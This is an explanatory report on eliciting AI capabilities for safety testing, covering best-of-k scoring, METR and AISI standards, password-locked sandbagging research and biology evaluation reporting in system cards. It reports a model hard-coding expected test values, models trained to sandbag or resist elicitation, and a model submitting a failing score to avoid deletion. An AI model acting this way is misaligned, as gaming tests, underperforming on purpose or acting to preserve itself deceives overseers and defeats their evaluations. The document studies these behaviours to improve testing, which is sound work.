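Counting the best attempt makes sense if the user can recognise it, as they can in many research tasks. For example, a program's running time is easy to measure, so a researcher can start forty agents overnight and keep the fastest program that still gives correct results. In one RE-Bench task, on predicting how a model's performance changes with its size, the agent can't see its score and so couldn't choose its best run. Google therefore used the average for that task.

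The time spent checking an agent's work can cancel most of the benefit of using it. At a 15% success rate, an agent needs about 6.7 attempts for each success. If a person can check an attempt in one minute, finding a good one takes about seven minutes. If each check takes an hour, it takes almost seven hours, which saves little on a job the person could have done in eight. Work that requires scientific judgement is often slow to check, because an expert may take longer to find the flaw in a plausible analysis than to redo it.

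Repeated attempts are also practical only when each one costs little. Making 43 attempts to speed up a small program is cheap, but nobody would run a month-long experiment on a large computing cluster 43 times in the hope that one attempt worked. A model directing expensive research would need to make good decisions on the first or second try, and pass@k on short tasks is weak evidence of whether it could.

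The best-scoring attempt may also have cheated. Anthropic described a run where Sonnet 3.7 had to speed up some code for training a model. It made the code seven times faster, compared with four times for the human solution. Further changes broke some of the tests. Instead of going back to its earlier version, it wrote code that recognised the tests and supplied the expected values. The finished program took about 82.5 seconds per step, compared with about 20 seconds for the original.

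That run could count as a great success or a complete failure, depending on when the testers measured it. For its internal research suite, Anthropic recorded the largest speedup during each trial, so the model gets credit for its good version. This is a fair measure of ability, since a user could save earlier versions automatically. But a tester who kept the version with the best test results, without reading the code, might have kept the one that cheated.

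### METR's rule for when testers have tried hard enough

Testers can always try another prompt or scaffold, so they need some way to decide when to stop. METR's 2024 guidelines propose a procedure. It aims to measure what a model could do with moderate further effort, without making the testers carry out all of that effort themselves. The steps are:

1. The testers divide their tasks into a development set, on which they can experiment freely, and a test set, which they keep for the final score.
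2. They do some basic elicitation. This includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. The agent gets at least a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way of handling tasks too long for it to read at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the testers use the one that performs best.
3. They run the development tasks, look at why the agent failed, and sort the failures. Besides the spurious and real failures described earlier, METR recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task might cause problems on another. A browsing tool that needs special instructions for each unusual website is an example.
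4. They fix all the spurious failures. They also work on the more serious ones until they have dealt with every major type, or with the top five and found that new types keep appearing.
5. They run the test set. If a spurious failure turns up there, they can repair it and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or simply count the run as a success. Real failures stand if the testers have already made a good-faith effort to fix such problems on the development set.
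6. They write a report that explains every run in which the agent got less than the best possible score. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough.

Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate an agent's ability. An agent that refuses at the first step might have failed at the fifth, just as Astra might have got some of its refused laboratory questions wrong. METR accepts this because it most wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, and because testers who think the result is too high can fix the cause of the failure and run the task again.

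METR is stricter about lucky successes, advising testers to alter and rerun the task only if the code has a clear bug or a new trial with people shows the task to be easier than expected. Otherwise, a company that wanted a low score could explain away its model's successes one by one. If the total falls significantly after testers exclude or repeat some runs, METR also treats that as a sign of gaming.

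Other warning signs concern elicitation directly. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests that something is wrong with the agent's setup. Very uneven results on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may suggest the same. Anthropic's runs varied widely, which by that standard deserved an explanation, although a hard task may also make an agent erratic.

The final declaration is the most useful part for outsiders because it can be checked. METR suggests having another team try to improve the score significantly after the testers have finished. The Sonnet 3.6 comparison comes close to such a check, since METR's higher score was already available when Anthropic published its own. Anthropic could have run its agent under METR's time limits and combined the runs in METR's way. Any remaining gap would then have pointed to the scaffold or the infrastructure.

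The procedure takes a lot of reading. For RE-Bench, Google examined the best, median and worst runs and used AI to look for obvious cheating, which is much less work than explaining every imperfect run. AISI produces thousands of records of agents' work, and *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) presents AISI's early results from analysing them. When METR published its guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them, so they describe a plausible standard with no record of catching under-elicitation.

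### AISI's standard for elicitation experiments

METR's guidelines help testers decide when to stop, but are less helpful for finding out whether a particular technique worked. If a team adds a self-criticism step to its scaffold and the score rises from 40% to 45%, the step may have helped, or the agent may have had a lucky set of runs. AISI spent two months standardising how its teams run such experiments.

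Its checklist requires researchers to have a suitable baseline for comparison. They also choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They guard against leaks between the tasks used to develop a technique and those used to judge it, to avoid fooling themselves. They record both failed and successful experiments in a common format so that other teams don't repeat them. There is also practical advice on finding serious failures, using tools properly and trying prompting techniques that might help.

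AISI treats some of this advice as provisional because elicitation is partly a craft, and it warns that methods often transfer badly between models and tasks. This happened on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. With the benchmark's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%. When the benchmark's developers ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it scored 78%, but Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than with the standard scaffold.

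The newer model scored worse than the older one when both used the same scaffold, but better when each used whichever of the two scaffolds gave it the higher score. A safety decision needs the second comparison, even though the first looks fairer, because the decision depends on the best score an attacker could get.

### Tests of AI research ability in 2026

The scores from early 2025 are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published records, shows Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding in about 97% of its runs, Opus 4.5 in 62% and Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. These are pass-or-fail rates, so they can't be compared with the normalised scores above. But a test that a model passes 97% of the time can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

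METR now uses RE-Bench as part of a larger set of tasks for estimating time horizons. It runs each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A 50% time horizon depends on how often the model succeeds, so one good run in eight counts for much less than it would under a best-of-eight rule. This makes the measure better suited to work that is hard to check, but more likely to understate what a user could get by trying repeatedly.

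In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 updates. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, which AISI developed. Sharing software should remove some of the infrastructure differences that Anthropic and Google both cited in 2025, but testers can still choose different scaffolds, time limits and numbers of attempts.

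Company reports from this period vary in what they cover. Google published its results in a separate document, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which includes machine-learning research among its areas of risk. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra details the elicitation for only some of its tests. In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, Anthropic based its case about automated research partly on a survey.

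A survey avoids the problem of a saturated benchmark, but its results depend on who is asked, much as benchmark results depend on the scaffold. People who have built good tools around a model may see abilities that occasional users miss, and enthusiasm can raise respondents' estimates as easily as poor tools can lower them. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the survey evidence, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

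That objection affects which attempts matter. Full automation requires a model that works reliably without help, so an average over single runs is a reasonable measure of it. Acceleration requires only that a model's occasional good results be worth the time a researcher spends finding them. A model that fails 85% of the time could therefore be valuable for acceleration even if it is useless for full automation, and a report on AI research ability would need both the average and the best-of-k score to show this.

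## Models trained to hide an ability: which elicitation methods find it

When Anthropic and METR got different scores for Sonnet 3.6, neither knew how high the score could have gone. To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. They can make one by training a model to hide something it can do. They then check how much of that ability each method recovers. Training a model to hide an ability creates an artificial form of sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability in a test, on purpose or because of training.

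### How researchers lock an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one experiment, a DeepSeek coding model learned to write programs about as badly as a model one-seventh its size unless it saw the password.

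The password reveals the true ability, so researchers can measure how much of the hidden part a method recovers without it:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, used such models to compare the standard elicitation methods. It tested them on programming and on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The locked models the team released include versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, two small models that anyone can download. The team also built a tougher kind of locked model with circuit-breaking, a technique that trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to change when the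 password is missing.

### What each method recovered

The main methods work like this:

- Few-shot prompting puts a few correctly solved examples in front of the question.
- Prefilling writes the first words of the model's reply for it, such as a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.
- Activation steering changes some of the model's internal signals while it works on the question.
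- Fine-tuning, in these experiments, uses correct answers as the training examples.
- Anti-refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies with requests that it would normally refuse.
- Noise injection makes small random changes to all the model's weights, in the hope of disrupting the hiding more than the ability.

On the multiple-choice questions, the two prompting methods recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and combining methods helped, but steering failed. The ability was harder to recover on the programming tasks, where only fine-tuning, including anti-refusal training, worked on the circuit-broken models. One possible reason is that a small change in a model's behavior can be enough to make it pick the right letter, while writing a working program takes hundreds of correct steps in a row. Hofstätter's team recommends fine-tuning whenever testers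 have the access to do it.

Two later papers tried similar comparisons and got different rankings. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested both kinds of locked model. They used a base version of Mistral, which only continues text, and an instruct version, which has had further training to follow instructions. These are the percentages of questions that the models answered correctly:

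| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

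The paper's own method looks for the parts of the model whose connections weaken most when the model underperforms, and trains only those parts. It was the most consistent method, though prompting, which takes little compute, did as well or better on three of the four models. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on the password-locked models, and its results varied a lot between runs.

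The number of training examples may explain this. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability when the answers were long, as in programming. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns little from a one-letter answer. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison. If they used about as many here, the low scores reflect a shortage of examples more than a weakness of fine-tuning.

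In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found that fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Noise injection recovered at most 3%, even though *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported gains on two models of this type.

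Le and colleagues also overturned part of the earlier conclusion about steering. The earlier version added a fixed push to the model's internal signals. Theirs sets one signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, and it recovered 94% to 101% on the same eleven models. In the model they examined most closely, the ability stayed hidden until the signal had moved about 60% of the way to its honest value, then appeared almost at once, so a push that stops short of that point looks like a complete failure. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the new version recovered 99% and 94% for the two Mistral models but only 44% for Gemma.

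A practical weakness of the new steering is that testers need a few examples of the model behaving honestly. In these experiments, Le and colleagues used the password to get them. When they didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden ability on questions about hazardous knowledge.

The measured recovery also depended on scoring. When Le and colleagues scored a circuit-broken model from the original study only by which answer letter it favoured, steering seemed to recover 89% of the ability. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%. On a circuit-broken model they built themselves, even fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the ability.

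### Why a report has to name the method

If a company reports only that it elicited its model, its method may have recovered nearly all of a hidden ability or almost none of it. Suppose a model scores 25% on a test but could score 65%, and the company's threshold is 50%. Recovering 99% of the difference would raise the score to about 65%, above the threshold, while recovering 44% would raise it to about 43%, still below. Le and colleagues got these two recovery rates from one method on two different models, so even naming the method may not tell readers how much ability was recovered.

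Few-shot prompting is just as uneven. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models that they had instructed to answer wrongly. On a test of general knowledge, including five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from about 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%. A tester who tried few-shot prompting only on the Mistral model would have concluded that the technique was useless or that the model knew very little.

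A report on a fine-tuning test should also give the number and source of the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the scores rose above Llama's own but often stayed far below what the models could do with the password. More examples of the same quality did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

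Training a model to copy human demonstrations could also make it worse at a task that models and people approach differently. Redwood Research notes that the AI agents tested on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

### Two questions that elicitation can answer

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do when conditions in real use differ from the test.

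Suppose a skilled red team works on a password-locked model for months and never finds the password. The team has good evidence that similar outsiders wouldn't find it either, so its results are a reasonable guide to what those outsiders could do with the model. But the team has learned little about what the model would do if the password appeared by chance in an ordinary document.

As with any rule-out claim, the limit on human users depends on how the testers compare with the attackers. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. Attackers get better tools over time, so testers have to repeat the work as published methods improve. Redwood doubts that any company could match the entire open-source community.

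Testers who only prompt a helpful-only model have to list the reasons it might underperform and show that its training would have removed them. Training would plausibly remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance would show up on many training tasks and the developers would train it away. It is less plausible that training would remove sandbagging on a few important tasks, because those tasks might never come up in training.

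Testers can instead fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works if the model also underperforms on the training examples and the training corrects it. With few tasks, the training set may by chance include none on which the model underperforms. For example, if testers split ten tasks at random into equal training and test sets, and the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include it.

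The same procedure can therefore answer the question about human users without answering the one about the model. METR's method of fixing every failure that looks easy to fix probably works better for the question about users, because a model that underperforms on purpose may look as if it can't do the task.

### How closely trained hiding resembles the natural kind

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for some other reason. A password is a simple switch, while natural underperformance may depend on context in complicated ways. Their models had also received special training to do the task well, so the good answers may have been easy to elicit. The weak answers were also imitations of strong ones, which helps reinforcement learning because it can only reward good answers that the model sometimes produces. Reinforcement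 learning did much worse when the starting answers were very poor, as in mathematics.

Experiments with very small models on a toy task tested part of this worry. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later through fine-tuning, but the total number was still small.

Redwood Research argues that a little training should stop a model from sandbagging, whatever the cause, because learning not to sandbag is a simple change. Success on several very different kinds of artificial sandbagging would support this, but the evidence so far is mixed. Le and colleagues found that their steering worked on models made to underperform by instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but each kind needed its own adjustment. An adjustment developed on a model instructed to fail recovered about 0% on a fine-tuned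 one. Since even two artificial kinds differ this much, testers can't assume that a natural kind would match either. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also describes models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning.

Even with more varied experiments, researchers could check recovery only up to the score a model gets with the password. If a model has an ability that nobody has seen it use, they have no such score to compare the result with. Password-locked models also test only whether a method can reach what some prompt would have revealed, so a method with 100% recovery could still miss everything that a better scaffold or a larger token budget would add.

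It is unclear how often models sandbag without being trained or told to. AISI found that models could sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to a summary of its report by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's testing.

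### Catching a sandbagger is harder than unlocking one

If an elicitation method raises a model's score sharply, the model may have been sandbagging. AISI tried to detect sandbagging this way in an exercise with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A separate team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

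With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two correctly. Coin tosses would average two and a half. This was a single exercise with one team, so it gives no reliable error rate.

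Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so the investigators couldn't treat a rise as proof of sandbagging.

Anti-refusal training didn't help, although it had worked in *The Elicitation Game*. Training on tasks where the models were already doing their best didn't help either. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. Testers therefore need demonstrations from the test they are worried about, or at least from one where the model is also holding back.

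A company deciding whether to release a model may not need to know why the first score was low. It can fine-tune the model, use the higher score and apply the safeguards appropriate to that score. A regulator who suspects that a company trained its model to fail does need to know the cause, and the exercise suggests that current methods can't reliably establish it. Both need someone who can demonstrate the task correctly. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples.

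## Biology tests in three company reports from 2025

Unlike researchers who lock an ability behind a password, readers of a system card don't know what score the model could reach, so they have to judge from the company's description whether the testing was good enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that description should contain for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The team came from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, among other places, and consulted 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies.

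STREAM has 28 criteria. A company gets one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing for less. The points are for reporting only, so a company could run a poor test and still get full marks if readers could see from the description that the test was poor. The details must appear in the same document as the result, so a company can't leave readers to look them up in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

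### What STREAM requires on elicitation

Three of the criteria deal with elicitation:

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the company tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had all its safeguards or fewer | If the company tested only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's |
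| Active safeguards | Which safeguards were on during each test, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't, and how much refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation methods | How the testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and whether they used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning | How they designed the prompts, what data they used for fine-tuning, the limits on time or tokens, and the sampling settings |

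The version matters because an early snapshot of a model is often less capable than the one the company releases. Safeguards matter because a determined user may get around them, so a score with safeguards on can be too low. The methods matter because outsiders can't check whether the testers reached the limit of the model's ability, and can only judge whether what the testers did was enough. McCaslin and colleagues add that a description of the fine-tuning data is much more informative than the words "custom fine-tuning" alone. This fits the experiments on locked models, where weak training examples left much of the ability hidden.

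They illustrate good reporting with an invented model that averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It scores 63.7% when the testers also raise the resource limits and keep the best of five answers. Another of their invented examples treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If both examples were about the same test, the model's score with the standard setup would count as strong evidence that it lacks the ability, but its score with the strongest setup would be too high to count.

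### How the three reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The reports were among the most detailed of the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

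For most of the tests, two people graded the reporting separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one person initially graded the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three graders then met to settle disagreements, voting if they had to, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. The comparison left out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, which STREAM doesn't yet cover.

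These are the best results for any single test in each report:

| Report | Best-reported test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A selection of general biology tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, tied with questions on hazardous knowledge | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests. Reporting also varied between tests in the same report. On a set of long-form questions about biological risk, OpenAI met only 8 of 22 applicable criteria.

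Reed and colleagues then pooled the reports and took the best grade that any test received on each criterion. This left 23 criteria, since some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen were met at least partly in one or more reports, eight of them in full. No report met any of the other seven, even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: an example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

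The 16 include criteria that a report met only in part, so none of the three reports met even the minimum on elicitation methods for any of its tests. The reports did contain some basic information about elicitation, but the minimum requires prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold together, so a company that mentioned only web search got no credit. Listing all four takes a few sentences.

A company can publish a lot about its tests and still leave out how they were set up. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic's Opus 4 report with a "high level of detail" on biology and chemistry, with ten or more evaluations over 16 pages, and rates the Gemini report "moderate". The ratings are based on the number of tests, the presence of numerical results and comparisons with people, and Anthropic was well ahead on these criteria.

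Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill, since each company left out something that a competitor published. All three used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, but it left out scores for human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave.

### One virology test, two answer forms

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Many questions include images, and the test is meant to cover practical knowledge that people can't simply look up. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology than o1.

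SecureBio recommends a harder form of the test, in which the model has to select every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have reached its ceiling and so could no longer separate the two models.

This was a choice of test form rather than elicitation, but it hid a difference just as a low token cap does. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the answer form may not explain the whole change. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

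Some arithmetic shows how much the form can matter. With five options, a guess at a single correct answer succeeds 20% of the time. If the model has to select all the correct options, there are 31 possible selections and a random one succeeds about 3% of the time. Suppose a model judges each of the five options separately and is right about each with probability p:

chance of getting the whole question right = p^5

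A model that judges about 81% of the options correctly would get about 35% of the questions right, and one that judges about 85% correctly would get about 44%. Those question scores match the results for o1 and o3, though the real models probably don't work this way and the real questions may have more or fewer options. On these assumptions, a four-point improvement on single options becomes a nine-point improvement on the test. The harder form of the test can therefore exaggerate a small difference as well as reveal a hidden one, and neither form gives a single correct measure of the gap between two models.

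The form also affects comparisons with people. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the harder form, answering questions in their own specialities. Comparing that score with a model's 59% on the easy form overstates the model's lead. The fair comparison is with o3's 44% on the harder form, which is still about twice the experts' score.

A change of settings on the same test later reversed the order of two models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it updated its version of the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard these as meaningful differences in dangerous ability, and all four scores are far above the experts' 0.221. It printed both sets of scores, so readers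 who remember the old ones won't think the models themselves changed.

### What a reader needs in order to check a rule-out claim

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could look at sample questions from the public benchmarks, but for most of the other tests, the companies gave so little detail that Ho and Berg mostly had to "take what the labs say on trust".

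They accept that some details could help an attacker, but doubt that this explains everything the companies left out. Describing the elicitation, or saying whether the red-teamers were experts, seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. They also note that companies have a reason to test too little, since finding a dangerous ability means extra safety work. In one of Anthropic's uplift trials, the threshold was hard to understand because it seemed to require a score of 125%, which would be impossible unless the scale went above 100%.

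Ho and Berg think a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk. A high score is ambiguous because written questions leave out the manual skill and equipment a real attempt would need. A rule-out claim therefore depends mostly on low scores, which poor elicitation also produces. To tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation, a reader needs to know at least four things about the test.

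Test results depend partly on whether the testers removed the model's refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. If it refused at the same rate on a capability test with similar prompts, and refusals counted as failures, it could score at most 34%, however much it knew. Testing a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, avoids most of this problem, but the extra training may make the model less capable. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. The safest practice is to test both versions and use the higher score.

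The reader also needs to know which tools the model had. ProtocolQA, a popular benchmark, tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg observe that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model with web access may only have to compare two documents. Without that access, it has to spot the error from its own knowledge, so it could score low even if it would be useful to someone with a browser.

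The number of attempts and how the testers combined their scores also matter. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the highest score to be the most informative in most cases. As with AI research tasks, the highest score is more informative when the user can tell which attempt is best, which a novice troubleshooting an experiment usually can't.

Finally, readers need a human baseline to interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest upgrade. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test, but the added scores still put Gemini at about expert level.

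A checkable claim might read: "A version of the model with refusals removed, using web search and Python, averaged 30% over ten runs and never exceeded 35%. Experts with the same tools averaged 60% on the same questions." Readers could still object that the questions were a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon, but they would know which setup produced the low score.

### The system cards of 2026

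Part of the question that the three 2025 reports addressed is now out of date. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card records a similar decision, to treat the system as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was. A company that assumes a model has an ability doesn't need a good test to justify the safeguards. Claims to have ruled out an ability now matter most at the next level of capability. At that level, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not.

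Anthropic is fairly clear about which model version it tested. Experts and other participants generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, while the automated tests for novel weapons used the final version. For the automated tests on known weapons, Anthropic says only that "several" scores came from the earlier snapshot, which is less detailed than the test-by-test labels STREAM requires. Anthropic calls the snapshot representative but doesn't estimate how it differs from the final model.

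A product name isn't enough to identify what a company tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and says Fable has strong biology safeguards to make it suitable for general release. The same biology test could therefore give very different scores for Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic says it removed safeguards from the helpful-only snapshot and used that snapshot where refusals would have lowered the scores. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions, but it doesn't say how many tasks were involved, a detail needed for full marks under STREAM.

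The clearest improvement is in the description of elicitation for one test, in which the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better ones. Anthropic reports minimal prompting, a graphics processor, standard scientific Python libraries, two hours of tool use, one million tokens and eight attempts. It also gives a baseline of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours. These details cover nearly all of STREAM's minimum, though not the scaffold, and include the resource limits that STREAM requires only for full marks. For its long-form virology tasks, Anthropic instead refers readers to earlier cards, whose details wouldn't count under STREAM's single-document rule.

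Because Anthropic published the limits, outsiders could question them. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher threshold but suspects under-elicitation on the RNA task. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They price a million tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, not counting the graphics processor. They want Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changes with more computing, or justify the current limit.

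Anthropic ran the RNA task with a larger budget of two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, but it also gave the model eight reports from earlier attempts, with their scores, and told it to improve on them. A higher score could come from the larger budget or from the reports, so the two runs don't show how capability changes with budget alone.

The number of attempts matters here too. Anthropic's higher mark for this test requires the model's average to beat the best human participant. One Mythos 5.1 attempt beat that person at prediction, but that isn't enough to meet the mark. A user with the same data, however, could set some of it aside, check which attempt predicted it best, and keep that one.

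In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) handled refusals best, scoring them both ways as described earlier. Its account of methods was weaker because it gave details for only some of the tests.

Google's November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of its four main areas. Google publishes the report separately from the model card. Under STREAM, describing the elicitation in one document would earn no credit for a result in the other, so Google would need to put both in the same document.

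Companies still have trouble saying in advance what test result would change their decisions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sets a mark for each automated test, such as 0.80 on the long-form virology tasks, where the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It had also published marks for individual tests in 2025, but Reed and colleagues complained that it didn't explain how the results would combine into a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model stays below the higher biology threshold but wants to know what number would have crossed it. In one exercise, no plan that people wrote with a model's help had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a mark set beforehand, readers can't tell whether a score of 4 would have changed Anthropic's decision or whether it would have taken a 9.

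## The same system tested by experts, crowdworkers, novices and automated tools

When a company judges a model by the plans people write with its help, the result depends partly on who those people are. MCNAIR, the group that reviewed Anthropic's biology findings on Mythos 5.1, points out that most of Anthropic's case rests on what experts and non-experts failed to get out of the model. Different people might have got more or less out of it.

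An ideal experiment would give the same model and task to several kinds of tester and change nothing else. Researchers have come closest to this in computer security, where hundreds of people and a program can attack the same target at little expense.

### People and programs attacking the same defences

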